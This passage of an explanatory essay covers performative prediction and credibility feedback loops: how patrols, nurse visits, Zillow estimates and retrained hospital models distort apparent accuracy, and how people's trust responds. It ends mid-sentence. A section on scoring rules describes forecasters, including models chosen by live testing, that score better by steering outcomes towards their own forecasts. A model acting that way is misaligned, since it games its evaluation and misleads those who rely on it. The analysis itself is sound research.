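A naive observer takes the hit rate at face value, assuming that police record crime 44 per cent of the time in areas a skilled tool picks and 20 per cent of the time in areas an unskilled tool picks. Under these assumptions, each hit is 0.44/0.20 = 2.2 times as likely with skill as without, and each miss is 0.56/0.80 = 0.7 times as likely.

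An observer who allows for the patrols expects more hits whether or not the tool has skill. If police would have recorded crime in 44 per cent of a skilled tool's flagged areas without extra patrols, the patrols would add 30 per cent of the remaining 56, raising the hit rate to 60.8 per cent. With the same patrols, a tool without skill would get 44 per cent. Multiplying the factors for 44 hits and 56 misses therefore gives this observer a very different answer from that of an observer who ignores the patrols.

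| | Naive observer | Observer who allows for the patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Expected hit rate with skill | 44% | 60.8% |
| Expected hit rate without skill | 20% | 44% |
| Factor for each hit | 2.2 | 1.382 |
| Factor for each miss | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| All 44 hits | 1.17 × 10¹⁵ | 1.51 × 10⁶ |
| All 56 misses | 2.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.12 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Likelihood ratio | about 2.5 million | about 1/310 |

From the same record, the naive observer finds odds of about 2.5 million to 1 that the tool has skill, while the other observer finds odds of about 310 to 1 that it doesn't.

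Allowing for the patrols changes the weight of the hits but not of the misses. A miss occurs only if an area would have had no recorded crime without the extra patrols, and the extra patrols then record none either. The chance that they record none is 1 − e whether or not the tool has skill, so it cancels out of the ratio.

The odds of 310 to 1 count against a tool with one fairly high level of skill. If the police would have recorded crime in 25 per cent of the flagged areas without the extra patrols, the expected hit rate would be 47.5 per cent, and the record would favour no skill by only about 1.3 to 1. The second observer can therefore rule out a very good tool with some confidence, but not a slightly useful one.

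If the response always produces the outcome (e = 1), every flagged case becomes a hit whether or not the tool has skill. Each hit then has a factor of 1 and there are no misses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however long the record is. This applies to the coma test if no patient survives the end of treatment. Even a thousand deaths should then not change an observer's confidence in the test.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002) study a related problem in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*. They imagine a scientific instrument that is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer that gives a positive result with a fixed probability a, whatever the truth. A run of positive results is good evidence that the instrument works when a is low, because a randomizer would rarely produce one. When a is high, such a run can even make a scientist more suspicious of the instrument. In the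 policing example, the expected hit rate of a useless tool is analogous to a. The patrols raise it from 20 to 44 per cent, which makes a useless tool harder to tell from a good one.

Bovens and Hartmann also analyse calibration, which here means checking an instrument against known facts. Their example is a technique for dating ancient artefacts, which archaeologists can test on stones with dates carved into them. In their model, a reliable technique always gives the right date, and a randomizer gives it with probability a. Two correct dates therefore multiply the odds that the technique is reliable by 1/a², which is 4 if a is 0.5 but only about 1.2 if a is 0.9. The check works because the stonemason carved the date without using the technique. If a museum dated its stones with the technique and then carved the results into them, every stone would match, however bad the technique was.

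### Why a longer or better record does not help

A larger sample would not correct the naive observer's mistake, because chance did not cause it. If the police flagged 10,000 areas and got 4,400 hits, the naive observer's odds in favour of skill would be a number about 640 digits long.

An observer who knows that the patrols have some effect, but not how large, can't learn its size from the hit rate either. A tool with no skill has an expected hit rate of 44 per cent if e is 0.30. The expected rate is the same if the police would have recorded crime in 30 per cent of the flagged areas anyway and e is 0.20, or in 44 per cent of them and e is zero. The likelihood ratio between any two of these explanations is 1, however long the record is.

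Recording more about each case may not solve the problem. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang consider a dataset that contains every case's features, prediction and outcome. If the model always gives the same prediction for the same features, the dataset has no cases with the same features but different predictions. In general, nobody can then separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features, even with unlimited data. They show that some randomness in the predictions removes this obstacle, as do certain assumptions about the form of the model or of its effect.

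Accurate record-keeping has a different limit. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) describe "outcome-based" updating, in which people decide how far to trust a source by comparing its reports with what turned out to be true, as when researchers compare pregnancy-test results with later pregnancies. They point out that this method assumes the final outcomes are completely reliable. More thorough records can help meet that condition when the patrols affect only what the police write down.

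However, when acting on a report changes the outcome, the comparison can mislead even if the condition holds, as can happen with the coma test. Outcome-based updating therefore also requires that the source's reports did not influence the outcomes.

The other method is "belief-based" updating, in which people trust a source more if it agrees with what they already think. It doesn't require known outcomes, but it has not done well in simulations. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, compared simulated agents that adjusted their trust this way with agents whose trust never changed. After ten pieces of evidence, the agents that adjusted their trust were about as accurate in their beliefs as the others, and sometimes slightly less accurate. They did somewhat better if they knew the base rate from the start. Hahn and colleagues also identified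 conditions in which none of the strategies they compared would help. A captain who stopped looking at crime records and judged the forecasts by her own sense of the city would not necessarily judge them better.

### When a hit rate is still informative

A decision-maker who knows e can work backwards from the hit rate. If s is the share of flagged cases that would have had the outcome anyway, then

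s = (h − e) / (1 − e).

With h = 0.44 and e = 0.30, s is 0.14/0.70, or 20 per cent. This is the base rate, so the tool has shown no skill. If the police know only that e is between 0.10 and 0.30, they can conclude that s is between 20 and 38 per cent, before allowing for chance. To narrow the range, they would need separate evidence about e, for example from sending extra patrols to some areas that the tool had not flagged.

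Whether e is small enough to ignore depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 20 per cent, an e of 0.05 raises a useless tool's hit rate to 24 per cent. With a base rate of 1 per cent, the same e raises it to almost 6 per cent, about six times the base rate. A response that rarely produces the outcome can therefore still make a tool that predicts something rare look much better than chance.

A hit rate can also help to compare two tools if people respond to both in the same way. In the policing example, a tool with s = 0.44 would get 60.8 per cent and a useless one 44 per cent, so the better tool still scores higher. But the response has narrowed the gap from 24 points to 16.8, and if e were 0.90 the gap would be only 2.4 points. At that value, the police would need about 34 times as many flagged areas to tell the two tools apart as they would if the patrols had no effect, based on the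 average evidence each case provides when the tool has skill.

A low hit rate is easier to interpret than a high one. If acting on a prediction never prevents the outcome, it can only add hits, so s can be no higher than the observed hit rate. If a tool flagged thousands of areas and the police recorded crime in only 15 per cent of them, even with extra patrols, the tool was not choosing unusually high-risk areas.

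Measuring outcomes independently can remove errors from how people keep records or choose which cases to check. The US Supreme Court considered this in a 2013 case about a drug-detection dog named Aldo. Florida's highest court had treated the dog's record in the field as the best evidence of its reliability. But officers may have no reason to search a car if the dog doesn't react to it, so they may never find out what it missed. The State of Tennessee's *Florida v. Harris*, a legal bulletin, quotes the Supreme Court's warning that field records may leave out a dog's false negatives and "markedly overstate" its false positives. The Court therefore preferred "controlled testing environments", according to EPIC's *Amicus Briefs*, a page by a privacy group that filed a brief in the case. In a controlled test, the examiner can hide the drugs and so know where they are whether or not the dog reacts.

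Independent measurement does not help when acting changes the outcome, since a second doctor could only confirm that the coma patient had died.

### When prevention hides skill

Successful prevention can make a good predictor look useless. Some hospital models, for example, predict which discharged patients will soon return. Suppose 20 per cent of patients normally return within a month, and a model flags 100 patients, 80 of whom would return without help. Nurses visit all 100 at home and prevent three quarters of those returns. Only 20 of the flagged patients come back, which is the normal rate, so the model seems no better than picking patients at random.

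A naive observer expects a skilled model to have a hit rate of 80 per cent and an unskilled one 20 per cent. Each of the 20 hits therefore multiplies the odds of skill by 4, and each of the 80 misses divides them by 4. The observer ends up with odds of 4⁶⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁶ to 1, that the model has no skill.

An observer who allows for the visits expects 20 per cent of flagged patients to return if the model has this skill. If it doesn't, the observer expects the visits to cut the usual 20 per cent to 5. Each hit is then 0.20/0.05 = 4 times as likely with skill as without, and each miss is 0.80/0.95 = 0.842 times as likely. Together, 20 hits and 80 misses give a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 million to 1 in favour of skill. If the visits had prevented every return, neither kind of model would have had any hits, and the likelihood ratio would have been 1.

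Some responses produce outcomes and prevent them at the same time. Extra patrols may deter some offences and record others that nobody would have reported. If p is the chance that acting prevents an outcome that would otherwise have occurred, the expected hit rate becomes

h = s(1 − p) + (1 − s)e.

Each percentage-point rise in s changes the hit rate by 1 − p − e percentage points. If p + e = 1, good and bad predictors get the same hit rate. If p + e is greater than 1, the better predictor gets the lower hit rate.

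Prevention can also lower a model's AUC. Suppose doctors start giving a new treatment, which always helps, to the patients a model rates as high-risk. These patients' outcomes improve and become more like everyone else's, so the AUC falls. van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest calling a model "beneficial self-defeating" if it helps patients but ranks them less well once doctors use it. They warn that a hospital might withdraw such a model because its AUC had fallen.

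But a fall in AUC can also accompany harm. If everyone used to receive the treatment and doctors now withhold it from low-risk patients, those patients do worse, the two groups again become more alike, and the AUC falls. A hospital can't tell from the AUC alone whether patients were helped or harmed. It also needs to know whom it treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

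They also prove that a model that was well calibrated on the hospital's old records will stay well calibrated in use only if, for each group of patients that it distinguishes, either their treatment did not change or the change made no difference to their outcomes. A hospital that kept only the models whose calibration held steady would therefore be keeping the ones that had not changed its patients' outcomes.

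## How reliance and apparent accuracy grow together

A decision-maker who follows a predictor more often after a run of hits will also produce more hits. An invented model, simpler than the published ones discussed below, shows how far this can go. Let r be reliance, measured here as the share of flagged cases that the decision-maker acts on. The earlier formula for a tool with no skill used the base rate, b, and the chance that acting produces the outcome, e. Now only the cases that the decision-maker acts on can yield extra hits, so the hit rate is b + (1 − b)er. Suppose the decision-maker takes this figure at face value and relies on the tool to exactly that extent in the next period. Next period's reliance, r′, is then

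r′ = b + (1 − b)er.

Let b = 0.20 and e = 0.90. In the first period nobody acts on the tool, and 20 per cent of its predictions come true. The decision-maker therefore acts on 20 per cent of the tool's predictions in the second period, and the hit rate rises to 34 per cent. Over the next two periods it rises to 45 and then 52 per cent, and it eventually settles at 71 per cent, although the tool still picks cases at random.

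Reliance stops changing when r′ = r. Putting r on both sides of the equation and solving for it gives

r = b / (1 − (1 − b)e),

which is 0.20/0.28, or 71 per cent. The process levels off because each extra point of reliance adds only (1 − b)e = 0.72 points to the hit rate, so each rise is 72 per cent as large as the one before. A decision-maker who started by acting on every prediction would come down to the same 71 per cent.

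The result depends heavily on e. With e at 0.30, as in the earlier patrol example, reliance would settle at 26 per cent, not far above the base rate. If acting always produced the outcome, reliance would rise to 100 per cent even with a base rate of 1 per cent, though it would then take about 69 periods to get halfway there.

Under the same rule, people can lose trust in a good predictor when acting on it prevents the outcome. Of the patients flagged by the hospital model described earlier, 80 per cent would return within a month. Suppose that a nurse's visit prevents three quarters of those returns. At reliance r, the hit rate is then 0.8(1 − 0.75r). Reliance starts at 80 per cent, moves to 32, then 61, then 44, and eventually settles at 50. The hospital would end up relying less on this model than the other decision-maker relied on a tool that picked cases at random. Fybish and Susnjak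 warn that if people prevent an outcome predicted by a public forecast, the public may conclude that the model was wrong and trust the next forecast less.

### Tipping points

Trust may respond more sharply than this. Suppose a police department ignores a tool whose hit rate is below 40 per cent, acts on all its predictions if the rate is above 60 per cent, and increases its reliance steadily in between. With b = 0.20 and e = 0.90 as before, the tipping point is a reliance of about 38 per cent. If the department starts by acting on 40 per cent of the predictions, its reliance rises to 44 per cent, then 58, then 100. If it starts at 35 per cent, its reliance falls to 26 per cent and then to zero.

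The tool is equally useless either way. The outcome depends on how much the department relied on it at the start, which could come from a persuasive salesman or an order from the mayor. Between the two thresholds, each extra point of reliance adds 0.72 points to the hit rate, and each extra point in the hit rate adds five points to reliance, so a one-point rise in reliance becomes a rise of 3.6 points. A tipping point requires the product of these two effects to be greater than 1 over some range, and in the first model it was always 0.72.

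In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) derives a similar condition for people who use an AI assistant at work. Each person can do a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or accept it after checking. Seeing colleagues skip the check makes skipping it feel normal. In a simplified version of the model, a workplace can have two stable levels of unchecked use only if θs > 4, where s is the strength of the colleagues' influence and θ is how consistently people choose the option that looks best to them. The loss from not checking must also fall within a certain range.

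In the full simulation of 400 people, however, the population never got stuck at a high or low level depending on where it had started, even with θs as high as 6. Biswas attributes this partly to differences between people, which smooth out the change. Influence from colleagues still raised the simulation's measure of overreliance from about 0.30 to 0.51. This increase came from imitation rather than hits, so the model is not direct evidence about credibility loops. But it suggests that a sharp tipping point is more likely where one person or one rule decides how far to trust a predictor than where many people decide separately.

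### A simulated housing market

In both of those models, the predictor stays the same. Developers often retrain machine learning models on recent outcomes, which adds an outcome feedback loop. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) simulates this loop with a dataset of Boston house prices.

The simulation starts by training a model on part of the data. Buyers then arrive one at a time, each for a different house. With probability p, a buyer uses the model's estimate and pays a price close to it. Otherwise the buyer pays the price in the original data. A smaller value of a second setting, s, makes the buyers who use the estimate follow it more closely. On a logarithmic scale, these buyers' prices scatter around the estimate with a variance of s times the model's latest measured squared error. Each new sale replaces the oldest one in the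 data, and the simulation retrains the model about every 20 sales.

Khritankov measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in prices that the model accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. As is standard, he calculated it on held-out data, which here means sales not used to train the model. R² still rose from round to round and tended to 1, because many of the held-out prices also came from buyers who had followed the estimates.

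If every buyer uses the estimate and s = 0.3, the squared gap between prices and estimates in the next round is about 30 per cent of what it was. Buyers then set prices around the new estimates with a squared gap of about 30 per cent of that smaller figure, so after three rounds less than 3 per cent of the original squared gap remains. Although the share of buyers who use the estimates is fixed, those buyers follow them more closely as the measured error falls, so the simulation also has growing trust built in.

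The effect requires many buyers to use the estimates and follow them closely. R² approached 1 faster when p was near 1 and s was near 0. When fewer than half of buyers used the estimates, R² sometimes fell or failed to reach 1, because the buyers' random choices added noise to the data. With p at 0.75, the effect appeared in a simple linear model only when s was below about 1.25, and in a more flexible model built from decision trees only when s was below 0.5. The flexible model did not improve steadily when Khritankov retrained it after nearly every sale.

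The linear model had a lower R² than the flexible one at first, but a higher R² after several rounds. A developer who compared the two on recent held-out sales would have changed their mind about which was better because the models had influenced the sale prices.

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, later gave conditions under which a repeatedly retrained model's measured errors shrink to zero, and others under which they spread out without limit. They tested the theory on two artificial datasets. Neither paper shows how real buyers behave. Khritankov assumes that buyers and sellers both regard the estimate as an unbiased market average, and says this assumption matters to the result.

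### Zillow's stated error

Zillow publishes its estimate of a home's value, called a Zestimate, with a range that indicates how far off it might be. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) models what happens when buyers and sellers use that range to decide how much to trust the estimate.

In their model, an owner values a home by mixing two numbers. Reliance, α, is the weight on the algorithm's estimate, and 1 − α is the weight on the owner's own judgement. The platform can't observe a home's true value, so it measures its error by comparing estimates with sale prices. But reliance pulls sale prices towards the estimates. If E is the error that the platform would measure if nobody saw the estimates, the error it measures and publishes is approximately

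S = (1 − α)E.

Owners know the typical error of their own valuations, P, and believe the published figure. They weight the two sources accordingly:

α = P² / (P² + S²).

This would be the right way to combine two independent estimates if S were correct. But S is too low, so owners rely on the algorithm too much, which lowers S again.

Malik and Manzoor work through a case with homes worth about $1 million, where P is $10,000 and E is $20,000. The table adds results for two other values of E, calculated from the same equations.

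| Error measured before launch | Reliance in the first three rounds | Final reliance | Final published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 10%, 12%, 13% | 13% | $26,200 |
| $20,000 | 20%, 28%, 33% | 50% | $10,000 |
| $15,000 | 31%, 48%, 62% | 100% | $0 |

In the middle row, the published error ends up at $10,000, although the algorithm's true error is nearly $19,000. In the bottom row, owners end up ignoring their own judgement, even though it was initially more accurate than the algorithm. This happens whenever E is less than twice P. In the $30,000 case, too, reliance would keep rising to 100 per cent if something pushed it above 87 per cent.

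A better algorithm is therefore more likely to end in full reliance, as Malik and Manzoor point out. Under full reliance, every home sells for exactly the algorithm's estimate, so the published error is zero. Sale prices then contain no new information from buyers and sellers, and Malik and Manzoor say that prices could become entirely random relative to true value.

Malik and Manzoor's own formula for the algorithm's true error supports a weaker conclusion. In the formula, the error hardly rises with reliance, because they treat errors on similar homes as independent, so those errors mostly cancel out when the algorithm averages past sales. Reliance does harm mainly because bargaining no longer corrects mistakes. Without an algorithm, buyers and sellers in the model learn from each other, which reduces a typical $10,000 error in valuation to about $4,100 in the sale price. In the bottom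 row of the table, sale prices would be off by the algorithm's full error of about $14,400.

Malik and Manzoor also measured reliance, using data on more than 750,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. When Zillow updates its algorithm, it sometimes revises its estimates for past dates, so they could find homes whose Zestimate at the time of listing had been higher or lower than the improved algorithm's estimate for that date. They matched homes whose Zestimates had been about 7 per cent too high with similar homes whose Zestimates had been about 7 per cent too low. The homes with the high Zestimates sold for 2.2 per cent more. Dividing this by the 14.2-point gap in the estimates gives a reliance of about 15 per cent. Reliance was about 10 per cent for large homes and 50 per cent for small ones, and it varied with the width of the range that Zillow displayed.

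In the model, the published error is only 15 per cent too small when reliance is 15 per cent, but would be 50 per cent too small if reliance were 50 per cent. So the measurements are consistent with somewhat overstated accuracy, especially for small homes, but not with a market in which people have stopped using their own judgement.

They also don't show that the loop is operating. The data support the model's two assumptions, that people use the estimates and that Zillow updates them from recent sales, but Malik and Manzoor write that this "does not confirm the mechanism or findings of our model". They also report that after Zillow announced a major update in June 2021, the average displayed range widened from 22.7 to 24.7 per cent of the home's value, even though the estimates had become more accurate. One explanation is that the earlier ranges were too narrow. A feedback loop could have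 caused that, but so could other things.

### Do markets correct the errors?

*Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) tracked about 800,000 homes in the same three cities for two years. It also used Zillow's updates to separate the effect of the Zestimate from other influences on price. If a home's Zestimate was 1 per cent higher before listing, the owner asked for 0.73 per cent more. Zillow then revised the Zestimate in light of the asking price. For a given asking price, a revised Zestimate that was 1 per cent higher raised the sale price by a further 0.08 per cent.

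They concluded that errors fade because each of these effects is less than one, so an error shrinks every time people pass it on. Averaging over many comparable homes reduces it further. In a simulation with 10,000 homes, they raised all the Zestimates by an average of 20 per cent, and prices returned to normal within about 60 simulated weeks.

Fu and colleagues used the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to test the loop with real prices. They looked at homes that were already for sale when the US government declared an emergency in March 2020, and identified postcodes where these homes sold for unexpectedly high or low prices. If the loop preserved errors, the price gap between the two kinds of postcode should have persisted or grown. Instead it shrank, and by September and October it was no longer statistically significant.

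This is good evidence against a lasting price bubble, but Malik and Manzoor did not predict one. In their model, errors on individual homes are as likely to be too low as too high, and they fade as long as owners put some weight on their own judgement. Their claim is about the published error and the trust people base on it, which Fu and colleagues did not test. Fu and colleagues' simulation also keeps people's response to the Zestimate constant, so it can't show what would happen if trust grew.

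The two studies differ on how strongly owners respond to Zestimates. Malik and Manzoor found that asking prices differed by only 1.4 per cent between their two groups of homes, which implies a response of about 0.1 rather than 0.73. If the higher figure is right, owners give Zestimates much more than 15 per cent weight when they choose an asking price.

Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, object that overestimates and underestimates can both push prices up instead of cancelling out. When demand is high, an owner whose home is overestimated will insist on getting the estimated price. If the estimate is too low, buyers who visit the home will see what it is worth and pay more, and the algorithm will treat the higher price as a sign that prices have risen across the neighbourhood. In a simulated city of about a million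 houses, prices rose faster when the estimates were less accurate. However, Silaghi and colleagues assume that no home ever sells for less than its estimate or its real value, whichever is higher, which rules out price falls that might have offset the rises. Fu and colleagues' evidence from real sales deserves more weight.

Zillow reports that its Zestimates have a median error of 1.83 per cent for homes that are for sale and 7.01 per cent for other homes. When a home is listed, the algorithm uses the asking price to revise the Zestimate, but the owner may have used the earlier Zestimate to choose that price. The 1.83 per cent therefore doesn't measure how well the algorithm could value a home by itself. The difference between the two error rates doesn't show that buyers trust the estimates too much, since an asking price contains real information about a home.

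### When retraining makes a hospital model worse

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a similar loop with records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays, about 10 per cent of which ended in death. A model predicts which patients will die. If it wrongly predicts death and the doctor trusts it, the simulation assumes the patient gets only palliative care and dies. The simulation then adds the patient to the data as a death and retrains the model.

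Adam and colleagues could see both the simulated and the real outcome for each patient. They tested the retrained model on records that its predictions had not altered. They focused on the false positive rate, the share of survivors for whom the model predicts death, which they initially set at 20 per cent. When doctors always trusted the model, the rate grew "uncontrollably" as the retraining continued.

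In a test with logistic regression, a standard statistical model, the AUC barely changed while the false positive rate climbed. The retrained model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but it gave more of them a risk above the threshold for predicting death. A hospital that watched only the AUC would have missed the increase in false positives. In another test, the problem did show up in the AUC, which was lower for a random forest retrained on the altered records than for one that was never retrained.

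Adam and colleagues then varied the doctors' trust. When doctors accepted only some of the predictions, the false positive rate rose more slowly. They also simulated doctors who kept their trust at 100 per cent minus the model's current false positive rate. This helped with one type of model but not with the random forest. To hold the random forest's false positive rate at 20 per cent on all the data so far, the simulation kept raising the model's threshold. The higher threshold lowered its false positive rate on the original records, which the doctors used to judge it, so they trusted it more.

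Those simulated doctors knew the false positive rate on the original, unaltered records. Adam and colleagues chose those records because the model had already influenced the newer ones, which may be all that real doctors have. Suppose 900 patients would survive with treatment, and the model wrongly predicts death for 180 of them, or 20 per cent. If doctors trust the model 80 per cent of the time, 144 of the 180 die. The hospital's records then show 36 false positives among 756 survivors, or under 5 per cent. Doctors who set their trust by that figure would raise their trust to 95 per cent, and to 99 per cent after the next group of patients, although the model had not changed.

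The false positive rate in this simulation and the R² in Khritankov's therefore seem to conflict mainly because the researchers tested the models on different data. Khritankov's held-out sales included prices that buyers had copied from the model's estimates, so the model appeared to improve. If Adam and colleagues had tested their model on the altered records, wrongly predicted deaths would have counted as correct.

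They describe their simulation as a worst case. It assumes that every patient whose doctor accepts a wrong prediction of death will die, and that the hospital keeps retraining the model without correcting for this.

### When accuracy pays

Nobody in the examples so far has tried to make the predictions come true, but a forecaster whose pay or reputation depends on accuracy may have a reason to. Economists and statisticians usually reward forecasters with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on such rules assumes that the forecast can't affect the outcome. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

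An invented example shows what can go wrong without it. A respected analyst publishes a probability p that a bank will fail. Some depositors react by withdrawing their money, so the bank's actual chance of failure is 0.3 + 0.5p. The analyst pays a penalty equal to the squared difference between p and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. This is the Brier score, a standard proper scoring rule. Working out the average penalty gives

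0.3 − 0.1p.

A forecast of 60 per cent is the only one that matches the chance of failure it creates, and its average penalty is 0.24. If the analyst instead announces that the bank is certain to fail, the chance of failure rises to 80 per cent and the average penalty falls to 0.20. The second forecast is less accurate as a probability, but it scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict. A client who chose analysts by their scores would therefore prefer the one whose forecast made the bank more likely to fail.

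*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that this is a general problem. When forecasts affect outcomes, the report with the best expected score usually does not match what the forecaster believes will happen once the report is out. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is limited, a scoring rule can be designed to bring the best report as close as desired to an honest one, but no scoring rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes.

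Other work changes how the forecaster competes or what the client does with the forecast. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) presents a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate a yes-or-no outcome in his model. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers a client who asks what would happen under each action and then chooses one. If two forecasters compete and one's gain is the other's loss, steering the client towards a predictable outcome makes the task easier for both, so neither gains by it. The paper also cites an earlier result by Yiling Chen and colleagues that a single forecaster will answer accurately if the client sometimes picks an action at random and every action has some chance of being picked. In a hospital, that would mean occasionally choosing a treatment the doctor believes is worse.

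A developer can unintentionally reward steering by testing several versions of a model with real customers and keeping the one with the fewest errors. That version may simply be the one whose predictions people follow most closely.

A platform may also benefit from leaving its stated error too low. Malik and Manzoor discuss this for property websites, though they do not include it in their model. Such sites earn most of their money from advertising, and a narrow range around an estimate makes it look more informative, which probably attracts visitors. A site could measure its true error by hiding its estimates for some homes or adding small random errors to them, but this would make the site less useful or invite public criticism. Some platforms also buy and resell homes. They trade in hundreds of homes, so random gains and losses average out, and they want to sell quickly. They could therefore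 profit from a market where people accept the algorithm's price without much bargaining.

Individual owners have little reason to press for a correction either. Each would benefit if the site hid its estimates of other people's homes, because the remaining estimates would then draw on prices that the algorithm had not influenced, but none would gain from hiding the estimate of their own home. Correction might come from the threat of regulation, from damage to the site's reputation, or from the market. Malik and Manzoor expect that if estimates in one neighbourhood stayed far too high for long enough, homes there would stop selling and people would stop trusting the estimates.

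## Whether people trust a predictor more after such hits

The models of growing reliance assume that people trust a predictor more after it has been right. A credibility feedback loop also requires them to overlook their own part in making it right. Psychologists have studied the first assumption much more than the second.

### Confidence in poor judgement

In 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people generally stay confident in their own judgement, even though studies had found that clinicians' predictions often had little or no value. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarized their explanation, which applies to decisions such as hiring, in *Behavioral Decision Theory*. An employer hires the applicants who seem promising and sees how they perform, but never finds out whether it was a mistake to reject the others, which is the problem of selective labels again. The employer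 can also affect how well the new staff do, for example by training them.

Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants would do well in a job, and that the employer's interviews do not predict which ones. If the employer hires 20 people, about 12 would do well anyway, and mentoring turns four of the other eight into good employees. The employer sees 16 successes and 4 failures, but cannot see that about 48 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have done well, even without a mentor.

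Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of this process. They varied the quality of the judgements and features of the task, such as the base rate, the share of cases selected and the effect of treating those cases. In the model, people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions. The model can show what feedback people would get, but Einhorn and Hogarth assumed how people would react to it.

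There is some evidence that people pay too little attention to the cases that would correct them. William Estes found in experiments with simulated opinion polls that participants remembered how many times an outcome had occurred rather than how probable it was. An employer who thinks this way remembers 16 good hires. To work out a success rate, the employer would need to count the failures too, and judging the interviews would also require information about the people who weren't hired. Einhorn and Hogarth connect this to a general reluctance to look for contrary evidence, which most attempts at training had failed to change.

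Investors face a similar problem. Fund companies close funds that perform badly, so anyone who looks only at the surviving funds will overestimate past returns. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) uses this example to argue that many errors of judgement come from the information people receive rather than from their reasoning. Feedback is accurate and plentiful in a "kind" environment but missing, poor or misleading in a "wicked" one. When Hogarth and Soyer let participants watch simulated outcomes one after another, the participants made fairly accurate probability judgements about problems that people usually get wrong. Learning from a record in this way would mislead them if their own actions had shaped it.

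### The doctor and the waiter

Hogarth and colleagues retell a story by the medical writer Lewis Thomas about a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who was known for recognizing typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed he could detect it from the tongue, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his forecast. He was always right, because he was carrying the infection from patient to patient on his hands.

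His forecasts helped cause the illness, and the resulting hits made his reputation. Thomas published the story in 1983, long after the events, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. But it suggests that people can easily miss their own influence when they can't see how it works.

Einhorn and Hogarth's 1981 review describes a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives them better service. If better service leads to better tips, his predictions will come true even if he can't tell who would tip well. He could test his judgment by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly.

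Suppose customers leave a generous tip 70 per cent of the time after good service and 30 per cent of the time after poor service, whoever they are. If the waiter normally gives good service only to those he expects to tip well, his predictions will seem accurate. If he swaps the service for ten customers of each kind, he can expect three generous tips from those he thought would tip well and seven from the others. The swap costs him nothing on average, because he loses four generous tips from one group and gains four from the other. It would cost him money only if good service increased tips more among the customers he normally favours.

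The waiter doesn't know this in advance, so he has to risk some income to learn whether his judgement is poor. Einhorn and Hogarth were not sure that people who understood this choice would decide to learn. The waiter's present method brings in reasonable tips, and he may care more about those than about whether he judges customers well.

People can also make the opposite mistake, known as an illusion of control, and think they caused something they didn't. Einhorn and Hogarth compare learning from irrelevant feedback to the "superstitious" behaviour that B. F. Skinner described in 1948. Skinner fed pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and most of them began to repeat particular movements as if these produced the food. An illusion of control would tend to weaken a credibility loop. If Captain Deployment overestimated the effect of her patrols, she would give the crime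 forecasts too little credit for her results. Evidence that people misjudge their own influence therefore supports the loop only if it shows that they underestimate it.

### Mistaking influence for agreement

Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, found a case where people do underestimate an influence. They asked students to guess the years of 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building. The first experiment had 120 students, 40 of whom acted as advisers. Two other students saw each adviser's guesses, one before making their own and the other after. Both then estimated the chance that the true year fell within a range around the adviser's guess, such as 1910 to 1930 for a guess of 1920.

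The order made a difference, though it should not have, because both students had the same information by that point. The students who saw the adviser's guess first made guesses much closer to it, with a median gap of 10 years instead of 50. They were also more confident in the adviser, putting the chance that the range contained the true year at 53.1 per cent on average, compared with 48.1 per cent for the other students. The range contained the true year only 18.5 per cent of the time.

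Koehler and Beauregard call this an illusion of confirmation. The adviser's guess pulled the student's towards it, and the student then treated the similarity as a sign that the adviser was right.

Thinking about the influence did not remove the illusion. In a second experiment, some students first rated how much the adviser had influenced their guess. The most common answer was the top of the scale, "heavily influenced", but these students were about as confident in the adviser as those who had skipped the rating. In a third experiment, students who had seen the adviser's guess had to say what they would have guessed without it. The median gap between their answers and the adviser's was 20 years, compared with 55 years for students who hadn't seen the adviser's guess. The students knew the adviser had influenced them but couldn't work out by how much.

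A police captain could likewise know that extra patrols lead to more recorded crime and still not adjust enough for it. However, Koehler and Beauregard's advisers changed only what the students believed, not the dates of the historical events. The effect on confidence was also small, at 5 percentage points in the first experiment and about 3 in the second. The students did not learn the true dates as they went along, so the experiments can't show what happens as apparent successes build up.

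### Judging advisers without knowing the answers

People often have to decide whether to trust someone before they know if that person was right. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) studied this with a visual task. In the first experiment, 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which had more. The task became harder or easier until each person was right about 71 per cent of the time. They then heard one of four recorded advisers and could change their answer. The advisers differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched it. Half of the volunteers got feedback on whether their final answer was right.

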